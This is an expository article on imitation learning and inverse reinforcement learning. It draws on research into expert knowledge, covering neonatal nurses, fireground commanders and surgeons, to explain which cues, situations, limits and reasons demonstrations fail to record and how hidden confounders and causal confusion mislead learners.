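# What expert demonstrations omit and how that limits learning objectives from them

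## Background on learning from demonstrations and studying experts

Learning from demonstrations means training a machine-learning system, the learner, on records of what an expert observed and did while performing a task. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hand-written score for good performance can end up rewarding the wrong thing, and that letting a robot learn by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. The learner should serve the objective, meaning what the task is meant to achieve, including its limits and the trade-offs among its goals, but demonstrations convey only part of this objective. Psychologists who study experts have long worked on the related question of how much of an expert's knowledge an outsider can discover by watching or asking.

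### A nurse and a premature baby

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units have to watch for necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills part of the tissue. An estimate from the early 1990s put the death rate at between 20 and 40 per cent of the babies who develop it. Catching it early matters a great deal, but the early signs are slight: a somewhat larger belly, hidden blood in the stool, a change of colour. Most of these signs also appear at some point in any baby's stay without meaning anything.

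Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals about cases they remembered. The nurses looked for combinations of signs. One or two early digestive signs made an experienced nurse suspicious enough to look for others. Nurses who saw two or more, together with signs of infection, usually went to a doctor or charge nurse so that feeding could be stopped. They treated a hard or discoloured abdomen as an emergency. They also judged each sign against what was normal for that baby, and searched the chart for a harmless explanation. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. One item on Militello's own list is the "look of the baby". The study is small, and Militello was surprised to find few differences between veteran and junior nurses, so it is stronger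 evidence that nurses assess babies this way than that they can learn to do so only through long experience.

Now suppose that a hospital kept camera footage of the cot, every monitor trace and every chart entry. These records would include the belly measurements and the minute at which the nurse called the doctor. They would not include the suspicion that began with the first sign, unless the nurse wrote it down, or show which features of the baby's appearance the nurse was relying on. They also would not show how many missed feeds the nurse considers equivalent to one false alarm, because a single night on the ward contains only one such decision and nothing to compare it with.

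### States, actions, policies and rewards

Researchers divide the recorded work into steps so that a machine can learn from it. The state is the situation in which the nurse chooses an action, including the baby's condition and the time since the last feed. The action is what the nurse does next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may give probabilities instead of a single answer. A reward function expresses an objective in numbers by scoring each step of behaviour. On this ward the objective is a healthy baby, and a reward function is someone's attempt to write that down, so the two can differ.

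In symbols, $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. The standard model, the Markov decision process, has two more parts: the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

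Immediate reward is a poor guide to what an expert should do. Stopping a feed costs the baby nutrition now and may save its life by tomorrow. The theory therefore needs a number for the long-run worth of an action, its value:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the possible next states.

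### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which means training a learner to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique by which a program learns from labelled photographs to name the object in a new one. The engineer collects $N$ pairs of states and actions, chooses a model $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (often a neural network), and adjusts $\theta$ to make the mismatch between prediction and record as small as possible. For a choice among distinct actions, a common measure of mismatch is

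$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the things the expert actually did.

That formula does not include the purpose of the task. It gives stopping a feed in time to save a baby the same weight as straightening a blanket, because each counts as one pair.

The pairs also omit how strongly the expert preferred the chosen action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), gives the example of a car at a crossroads. The learner receives the label "turn right" but not the strength of the driver's preference, which might have been 80 to 20. Unless the driver passes the same spot many times, an obvious choice and a near tie look identical in the data.

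### Inverse reinforcement learning

The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds a policy that earns high reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain intersection, and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference the robot can apply to streets missing from the demonstrations.

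In many versions the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable properties such as the speed limit and $w$ holds the weights to be learned. The algorithm typically alternates between adjusting the weights and computing a policy that does well under them. The learner can do nearly as well as the expert without recovering the true weights. If its expected discounted feature totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and the true weight vector has length at most one, then its total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. This guarantee assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed features. If the nurse responds to a baby's colour and no feature describes colour, the guarantee does not cover that response.

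Experts are not perfectly consistent, so the inference needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward when people sometimes slip. The standard one is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, Q^*_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta \, Q^*_R(s,a')\right)}$$

Here $P(a \mid s,R)$ is the probability that an expert with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of that action under $R$, as defined above. The denominator sums over every available action $a'$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $\beta \geq 0$ sets how reliably the expert picks higher-value actions. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action.

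Suppose the nurse can only stop a feed or continue it, and stopping is worth one unit more. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that the nurse stops the feed about 73 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, about 95 per cent. For either value of $\beta$, the model predicts fewer mistakes as the difference in value between the two options grows.

The learner then runs the formula backwards. It multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions under a candidate reward function, and compares the result across candidates. In the Bayesian form that *Showing versus Doing* (2026) sets out,

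$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $P(R)$ is how plausible the reward function seemed beforehand, and $\prod_t$ multiplies over the recorded steps. The answer need not be unique. Several reward functions can fit the data equally well, however much data there is, a condition known as partial identifiability.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Part of its appeal is that adding an irrelevant option doesn't change the relative odds of the existing ones. But the model requires the expert to know the reward function and, in effect, respond to the long-run value of every available action. It treats an expert who never noticed an option the same as one who considered and rejected it.

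A related difficulty is deciding which options to put in the denominator. In a demonstration, the alternatives are all the things the expert could have done instead, and nobody writes them down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which extends the same model to many kinds of human feedback, warns that when the set of options is implicit, the learner may guess it wrongly and infer a worse reward function.

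### Tacit knowledge and the study of experts

The idea that experts know things they cannot explain is much older than these algorithms. Its best-known source is Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains why experts cannot fully describe what they do. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Attending to the adjustments spoils the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. People can recognize a mood in a face but can say only vaguely which signs they relied on. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from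 a book cannot use them until bedside practice has taught the student what they look like.

How far outsiders can recover tacit knowledge is disputed, and Polanyi's wording allows two readings. *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes a weak reading, in which skilled people follow rules that they don't need to state, from a strong one, in which nobody could state the rules. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but insisted that such studies are always incomplete. The weak reading is more encouraging for anyone training a machine, because a good interview or an analysis of behaviour might still uncover a rule that was merely left unstated.

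Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide during a task. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) dates the name to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over repetitive physical jobs, the remaining work was increasingly mental, and existing methods of task analysis dealt mainly with behaviour an observer could see. The nurse interviews were an example of the newer approach and used the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert repeatedly through one difficult incident from the expert's own experience.

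Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job, often under time pressure and uncertainty. It took shape as a field at a conference in 1989. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) recalls that the US Army had been funding several of the researchers since the mid-1980s, and that the Navy took an interest after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988. Earlier research had mostly measured people against formal ideals of choice, while the new group observed how people made decisions in real settings.

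Klein's team's findings fit poorly with the noisy-rationality formula. In interviews about difficult fires, fireground commanders rarely described comparing options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a typical response, imagined how it would play out and, if it seemed workable, went ahead. Klein estimates that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of decisions fit this pattern, based on what the commanders remembered. A commander who stops at the first workable plan has shown only that the plan was good enough, but a learner that applies the formula with a high $\beta$ will infer that it beat every alternative. The error may be small where experts' first ideas are usually strong, and Klein and colleagues did find that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. Even then, the formula describes the pattern of experts' choices rather than how they make them.

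### Saying, showing and recording

A demonstration may leave out what the expert knows because the expert did not say it, the expert's actions did not show it, or the recording did not capture it. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they have different remedies.

Experts fail to say some things that their behaviour shows. Polanyi held that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules of the craft that the master does not know explicitly. Similarly, a nurse who cannot describe how a sick baby looks still recognises one and calls the doctor. The best argument for collecting demonstrations is that they can contain knowledge that no questionnaire would elicit.

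Behaviour also doesn't show some things that the expert could easily say. A nurse might have a firm rule never to give a certain drug without a colleague's check. If a colleague was always on hand during the recorded weeks, the demonstrations contain no case of the nurse refusing, and filming those weeks with more cameras would not change that. An expert's purposes are also hard to see. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) gives the example of a human resources director who must allocate new resources during a rapid shift to flexible home-working. An observer can see when the director decides and what steps follow, but has much more trouble seeing how and why the director made the decision.

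A recording can also lose things that the expert perceived and acted on. Polanyi tells a story about Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when he was shown photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, but recognised him in a film of Gold walking about. The photographs lacked something that Fuchs's recognition depended on. Similarly, if a camera with poor colour records the nurse's work, the data include the call to the doctor but not the reason for it. In the notation above, the expert chose according to the full state $s$, while the learner has only part of it. A better sensor could fix that, but more footage from the same camera might not.

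A piece of knowledge can fall into more than one of these gaps. For example, the baby's appearance is hard both to describe and to film.

Four kinds of omission recur in demonstrations:

- **Cues.** These are the perceptible signs that an expert uses to judge a situation. Some never enter the record.
- **Situations.** Experts seldom meet some states, and prevent others from arising, so the data contain few examples of what to do there.
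- **Limits and priorities.** An expert may respect a boundary that nothing in the recorded work ever tested, or hold a ranking of goals that never came into conflict.
- **Reasons.** A record of actions can leave out why the expert took them.

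## Why experts leave out part of what they know

The usual explanation for why experts describe their work so incompletely is that practice changes the form of their knowledge. A beginner works from instructions and could recite them. Years later, the same person does the job without the instructions and may struggle to state them. Psychologists use the term "automated knowledge" for knowledge that practice has made so fast and effortless that people no longer notice using it.

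### How practice automates a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera, called the scope, through the large bowel. A trainee starts by learning facts, which psychologists call declarative knowledge. One might be "if the scope bends into a loop, pull back and straighten it before going on". To use this fact, the trainee has to recall it, decide whether it applies, and turn it into hand movements. This is slow and takes up most of the trainee's attention. Clark et al. (2010), in *An Analysis of the Failure of Electronic Media and Discovery-Based Learning*, cite an estimate that people can think about only three or four new things at once.

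In the standard account, which owes much to the psychologist John Anderson, the trainee stops recalling the sentence as they repeat the task. A certain feel of resistance now leads directly to a certain movement of the wrist. This is procedural knowledge, which means knowing how to do something.

Then steps that always follow one another merge. Feeling the resistance, judging that it means a loop, deciding to pull back and turning the wrist used to be four steps, and the trainee could notice each one. Once they merge, the doctor notices the resistance at the start and the straightened scope at the end, but no longer notices the judgment in between. Further practice makes the whole routine faster and more reliable.

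In *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, the blogger jtpeterson lists what a left turn at a junction involves, including lane position, oncoming traffic, pedestrians, the car behind and the colour of the light. The turn doesn't feel like a series of decisions to a driver with years of practice.

If this account is right, experts who explain a procedure have to reconstruct it from the parts they still notice, mostly goals and results. They should be better at explaining what to do than how to do it, and the decisions they make within a routine should be among the first things they leave out.

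### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

Experience also changes how people choose. Klein's team turned the pattern it found among fireground commanders into the recognition-primed decision model. In the model, a commander who recognises the kind of fire knows a typical response, which goals make sense, which cues to watch and what to expect next. If those expectations are not met, for example because a small kitchen fire does not shrink when the crew sprays it, the commander has probably misjudged the kind of fire and needs to look again.

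The commander then imagines carrying out the typical response in this particular building. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the response, and if no adjustment helps, they drop it and think of another. In the easiest cases, commanders act without imagining the response first.

Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes the rescue of a woman who had fallen from a road bridge onto the metal supports of a sign. The lieutenant in charge imagined fitting one kind of rescue harness and realized that the crew could not get it onto her safely. The lieutenant imagined using a second device and rejected it for the same reason. Then the lieutenant thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to a ladder, imagined sliding it under her and buckling it, and went ahead. A film of the rescue would show the crew fitting the ladder belt, but not the two options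 the lieutenant had rejected.

It is possible to write down how little such a film reveals. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the plans in the order in which they come to mind, $V(a)$ how well a plan turns out when the commander imagines it, and $c$ the standard that a plan has to meet. The commander acts on plan $a_k$ when

$$V(a_k) \geq c \quad \text{and} \quad V(a_j) < c \;\text{ for every } j < k$$

The commander never considers plans later in the list, and so has no opinion of them. An interviewer who hears about the two rejected devices learns that the ladder belt seemed better than both. Someone who has only the film doesn't know whether the belt was the first idea or the third, but can conclude that $V(a_k) \geq c$ without knowing $c$.

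Not all expert decisions work this way. Surgeons interviewed for *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management* described making key decisions in the operating theatre either intuitively or analytically, and which one they used was unrelated to how much time pressure they felt. A surgeon who decides analytically may well compare options, but does so silently, so a video doesn't capture that comparison either.

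### What surgeons said while teaching

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) at the University of Southern California tried to count what experts leave out. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, performing a colonoscopy in front of junior residents. The researchers asked the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, and an interviewer went through the film with them and asked about their decisions. From the interviews, the team listed 26 essential steps and a separate set of decision points, then checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned on film.

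| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Every surgeon did worse on "how" than on "what", as the account of automation predicts.

Some of the same researchers later ran a more detailed study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (Sullivan, Yates and colleagues, 2014). It covered the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway so that the patient can breathe through a tube. Three surgeons taught the operation on video. In interviews afterwards, they first described it unaided and then answered structured questions. The team also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps: 14 of clinical knowledge, 27 actions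 and 5 decisions.

While teaching, the surgeons omitted on average 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge steps, 51 per cent of the action steps and 73 per cent of the decision steps. They explained how to carry out only 13 per cent of the action steps. In the interviews, they described 44 per cent of the steps on the list (about 20) without prompting and 66 per cent (about 31) with prompting.

Three surgeons are a very small sample. Each could have mentioned five decisions, so the omission rate of 73 per cent means they missed 11 out of 15. One more mention would have lowered the rate by almost seven points.

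The omission rates also depend on the list of steps. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) describe how a team at the same university made a list for the same operation. Six trauma surgeons gave separate interviews and corrected the write-ups, and the team merged the results into one document for all six to review. A merged list can include a step that a particular surgeon never takes, so a difference in technique is scored as an omission. The list also lacks anything that none of the surgeons thought to mention, which lowers the omission rates. It is hard to say which error is larger.

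Automation may not explain all of the missing steps. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues wrote that experts have "literally lost access" to the behaviour and decisions involved in a skill, but surgeons who can supply another 11 steps when asked have not lost access to those 11. They may have thought them too obvious to mention, or not thought of them. Automation also depends on repetition, and Campbell and colleagues point out that even expert surgeons don't perform cricothyrotomies very often. Some of the surgeons may have been a little rusty. Automation is most convincing as an explanation for the 13 per cent figure, because "how" is the part that should fade from awareness first.

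### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Writers on training often repeat that experts omit about 70 per cent of what they know, but they disagree on what the 70 per cent is a percentage of.

Clark et al. say that training based only on experts' own accounts lacks about 70 per cent of the information people need in order to learn and perform the task. They cite a short book chapter, Feldon and Clark's *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis* (2006). A course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, applies the figure only to decisions. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer do the same in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), but they cite a different 2006 chapter.

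The boldest claim, made by Koedinger in *Practical learning research at scale*, is that experts are consciously aware of only about 30 per cent of what they know. Koedinger attributes this to a series of task analyses by Clark. The figure implies that about 70 per cent is outside experts' awareness, but Clark (2010), in slides for a talk, used 70 per cent for nearly the opposite quantity, the share of knowledge that an analyst can capture by interviewing three or four successful experts.

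These many citations all trace back to Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California who also co-wrote the colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy studies. The number may still be right, but they don't independently confirm it.

The evidence that experts leave out part of what they know is strongest for decisions. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found that surgeons omitted nearly 70 per cent of the decision steps when they described, without help, how to place a shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. For cricothyrotomy, surgeons omitted 73 per cent of the decision steps but closer to half of the action steps. The three colonoscopy surgeons omitted between 57 and 75 per cent of the decision steps. The results for decisions are reasonably consistent, but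 they come from a handful of surgeons and an overlapping group of researchers.

Koedinger's version does not follow from any of these studies. A researcher needs a full list of a procedure's steps to calculate what percentage someone omitted, and nobody has a full list of what an expert knows. An expert's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that they are unaware of it, as the effect of prompting showed. The studies give reason to expect that a surgeon explaining a complex procedure unaided will skip more than half of the decisions, but they provide no specific figure for pilots, programmers or judges.

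A percentage of missing steps also does not measure mistakes. *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy* (Feldon, 2007) reviews evidence that experts who rely on free recall to describe their strategies introduce both errors and omissions into teaching materials.

### A step can go unmentioned and still be in the demonstration

All these figures measure only what surgeons said, but a demonstration also records what they did. A surgeon who never mentioned lubricating the scope presumably still lubricated it, and a well-placed camera would have recorded it. The 51 per cent rate for action steps therefore does not measure the share of actions missing from a demonstration, which could be close to zero in a good recording.

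Decisions are harder to capture. One item on the colonoscopy list is whether to give glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. The film shows the injection but not the reason for it, and it shows nothing if the surgeon considers the drug and decides against it. Another item is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The surgeon judges this partly by the resistance of the scope, which a video camera does not record. The share of decisions missing from a demonstration therefore depends on which sensors were used and what came up with that patient. These studies scored only the experts' words, so measuring that share would require scoring the recordings themselves.

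Given these figures, an engineer still can't count on a surgeon's narration to fill the gaps in a video. Narration also has large gaps, likely in some of the same places. Decisions are often hard to see on film, and they were also the kind of step that surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study omitted most often.

### How far to trust what experts do say

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, raises the separate worry that people misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

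Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people give a plausible one based on common beliefs about what causes what. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), and later in the book *Protocol Analysis*, that people can accurately report the thoughts in their attention while they work. The researcher should ask them to say whatever passes through their minds during the task, but not to explain it. A report given immediately afterwards can also be good, because the thoughts are still in memory. But when people are asked about causes, they have to infer something they may never have attended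 to, and having to explain can change how they do the task.

On this view, the stockings study was an unfair test because no single shopper could have observed the effect of position, which shows up only when someone counts the choices of many shoppers.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. Ericsson and Simon accepted that, with practice, people can stop attending to the intermediate steps of a process and so be unable to report them. Thinking aloud is therefore better suited to following someone through an unfamiliar problem than to uncovering the routines an expert no longer notices, which it does poorly.

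Ericsson and Simon defend questions like "What are you looking at now?", while Nisbett and Wilson distrust questions like "Why did you call the doctor?" Asked the second question, the neonatal nurse may cite the baby's swollen belly, because textbooks list that sign, even though a change of colour first caused concern. An engineer who built that answer into a reward function would give weight to the swollen belly and none to the change of colour.

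Much of the evidence about experts falls between these two kinds of report. The colonoscopy surgeons were thinking aloud, but they were also explaining the procedure to residents, which Ericsson and Simon would treat as a different task. Klein's commanders were recalling incidents, sometimes long afterwards. A commander can probably remember which plans came to mind, but both camps would doubt the commander's word on whether some faster comparison took place unnoticed, because that is a question about process. The interviews are therefore good evidence that commanders seldom notice themselves comparing options, but weaker evidence that no comparison takes place.

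## Cues the expert perceives and the record lacks

A video of a colonoscopy shows the surgeon straightening the scope but not the resistance that prompted it. A model trained on such videos can miss this cue and still score well on the usual tests.

### A hazard missing from the record

Suppose a driver meets a hazard 10 per cent of the time, always brakes for it and never brakes otherwise. The record includes the road, the speed and the pedals, but nothing that distinguishes moments with a hazard from moments without one. To the learner, every moment is therefore the same state, in which the driver brakes 10 per cent of the time.

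Behaviour cloning therefore learns a 10 per cent probability of braking. If the car chooses its actions with the learned probabilities, it brakes as often as the driver did, but at random, in only 10 per cent of hazards and 10 per cent of safe moments. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it never brakes, yet its actions match the driver's 90 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that needless braking costs 1 unit and failing to brake for a hazard costs 100.

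| Policy without access to the hazard | Agrees with the driver | Brakes in hazards | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at random, 10% of the time | 82% | 10% | 9.09 |
| Never brake | 90% | 0% | 10 |
| Always brake | 10% | 100% | 0.9 |

For a car that can't detect hazards, the best of these policies by far is to brake all the time, which in practice would mean something like driving slowly wherever the view is poor. The driver had a clear view and never needed to do this, so the demonstrations contain no example of it, and it ranks last in a test of agreement with the driver.

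Inverse reinforcement learning also fails on the same record. If a driver brakes 10 per cent of the time in some state, the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$ implies that the driver values driving on about 2.2 units more than braking, since $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The learner therefore treats all the braking as mistakes, although the driver made none.

A confounder is a hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. An algorithm with no record of the season may learn that raising prices always increases sales. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, earlier work on imitation learning either ignored confounders or relied on variables that the learner could fully observe.

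### When copying still works

Some missing cues do no harm, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out which ones. Its example is a drone that films motorway traffic from above. The drone records the speeds and positions of the cars but cannot see the tail light of the car in front, which a driver also watches.

In a simplified version of the driving example, every variable is 0 or 1. The right acceleration is 1 when the traffic and the light match, and 0 when they differ. The driver sees both, follows this rule and always scores 1. But the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic, so the driver's choices look like coin tosses to a learner that has only the traffic record. Copying them scores 0.5 on average, and no other rule based on the traffic alone does better.

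Zhang and colleagues tell harmful omissions from harmless ones with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. In the tail-light case, the traffic directly influences the light, the driver's acceleration and the outcome. The light directly influences the acceleration and the outcome, and the acceleration directly influences the outcome. Imitation fails here because the light is missing from the record and directly influences both the acceleration and the outcome.

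Without the arrow from the light to the outcome, the diagram describes a driver who eases off at the sight of any brake light, even one too far ahead to matter. The light still influences what the driver does, but it no longer affects which acceleration is best. A learner that copies the driver's mix of accelerations for each traffic situation will get the same results as the driver, although it will ease off at different moments.

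The general test, which they call the $\pi$-backdoor criterion, is

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}}$$

Here $X$ is the action, $Y$ is the outcome, and $Z$ is a set of recorded variables that the learner can use as inputs. $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram with every arrow out of $X$ removed, so that the action no longer influences anything. The formula requires that, in this diagram, $X$ provides no further information about $Y$ once $Z is known. If some set $Z$ meets this condition, the learner can match the expert's results by copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of $Z$. If no set does, no method can guarantee a match in every case that fits the diagram.

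Extra inputs can make imitation worse. In one of the paper's simulations, the record also includes whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car responds to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects the outcome. The expert's actions don't depend on the weather, but a learner that uses the left-hand car as an input picks up some of that car's response to the weather, so its results differ from the expert's. The gap between the two distributions of outcomes was 0.29 with the extra input and 0.002 without it.

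Even when the criterion fails, the frequencies in the data may still make imitation possible. Suppose the action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable. The learner can then choose its actions so that this variable turns out as it did for the expert. On a small test problem with images of handwritten digits, this approach left a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for cloning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to find policies that can do better than the expert, provided the learner knows something about the form of the reward function.

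The criterion has two practical weaknesses. It gives a yes-or-no answer, so a hidden cue that barely affects the outcome fails it just as a vital one does. It also needs a correct diagram, which nobody can draw without knowing, for example, that drivers watch tail lights. Experts often omit such cues when they describe their work, although an interview may reveal them, as it did with the early signs of infection that neonatal nurses noticed.

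### When the learner mistakes an effect for a cause

A learner can also fail when the record contains everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car trained on images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many video frames, so the light reliably predicts whether the driver will be braking in the next one. The learner comes to rely on the light instead of the pedestrian ahead. When the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake because the light is off. The same network drives well when trained with the dashboard masked out.

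This is causal confusion, and it differs from the unrecorded hazard because the pedestrian appears in the image. To reproduce it, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's inputs in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. Learners with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match learners without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than learners without the extra input, but played worse.

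They also cite another group's experiment in a driving simulator, which compared a learner given the car's past positions with one that was not. The learner with the history predicted recorded driving better. When it drove in the simulator, however, it covered about half the distance the other learner did and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for the other, though the collision counts varied widely.

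One remedy is to train a single network that can work with any subset of the inputs, and then find out which subset to use. This can be done by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and scoring each run. On two simple control tasks, scoring runs identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert helped on those tasks but not on the Atari games. However, engineers often turn to demonstrations because they have no good way to score the task.

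Neither method would help with the unrecorded hazard. The network could try every subset of its inputs and find none that contains the information.

### What a history of past steps can reveal

A longer history can make up for a missing cue only if the cue lasts for a while and leaves traces in the record. On an icy road, a driver brakes early and gently at every junction, so a learner could infer ice from the last ten minutes of driving even if no sensor measured it. But when a driver brakes for a child who runs into the road, the earlier driving contains no sign of the child.

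Another problem is that the last ten minutes contain the expert's driving during training, but the car's own driving once it is on its own. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows what can go wrong in a game with five levers. One lever is correct in each round. The expert knows which and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a noisy signal of whether it chose correctly.

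Suppose that one of five levers is correct, the expert pulls it 90 per cent of the time, and the signal is right 60 per cent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets a negative signal. A pull by the expert would be strong evidence that the lever is correct, because the expert is 36 times as likely to pull the correct lever as any particular wrong one. The negative signal lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's will rate the lever 24 times as likely to be correct as any other and pull it again, growing more certain with each repetition.

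In some of the settings Swamy and colleagues tested, a cloned learner still did no better than chance after 2,000 steps. Engineers have seen cloned cars do something similar, repeating their last steering or braking command.

The problem goes away if the learner practises during training and the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reaches. The learner then learns not to treat its own past actions as evidence about the hidden cue. Swamy and colleagues prove that such training can match the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals the cue and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Their experiments with simulated running robots, whose target speed only the expert knew, fit this account. Adding five steps of history harmed a learner trained by behavioural cloning but not one trained with an interactive expert. However,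 the guarantee ignores the harm done by early mistakes, which may be tolerable for a gambler trying slot machines but not for a car that discovers a hazard by failing to brake for it.

### Cues only the expert sees, and noise that nobody sees

Often no expert is available to answer questions, and engineers have only a fixed set of recordings. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, designed a method for this case. They divide hidden variables into those the expert sees and those the expert does not. In their airline example, the pricing expert knows about seasons and coming events, which the dataset leaves out. Operating costs also move the final price, but the expert doesn't know them when setting the profit margin. The recorded action is then

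$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded state at step $t$, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert sees, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. The learner should reproduce the expert's response to $u^o_t$ and ignore $u^\varepsilon_t$.

Past steps can partly stand in for the expert's private knowledge. If fares have been high for three weeks, it is probably holiday season. The learner's best target is the expert's average response, given the history $h_t$ of recorded states and actions:

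$$\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) \mid h_t\right]$$

If two seasons are equally plausible given the history, the learner sets the average of the expert's prices for them, which may suit neither season.

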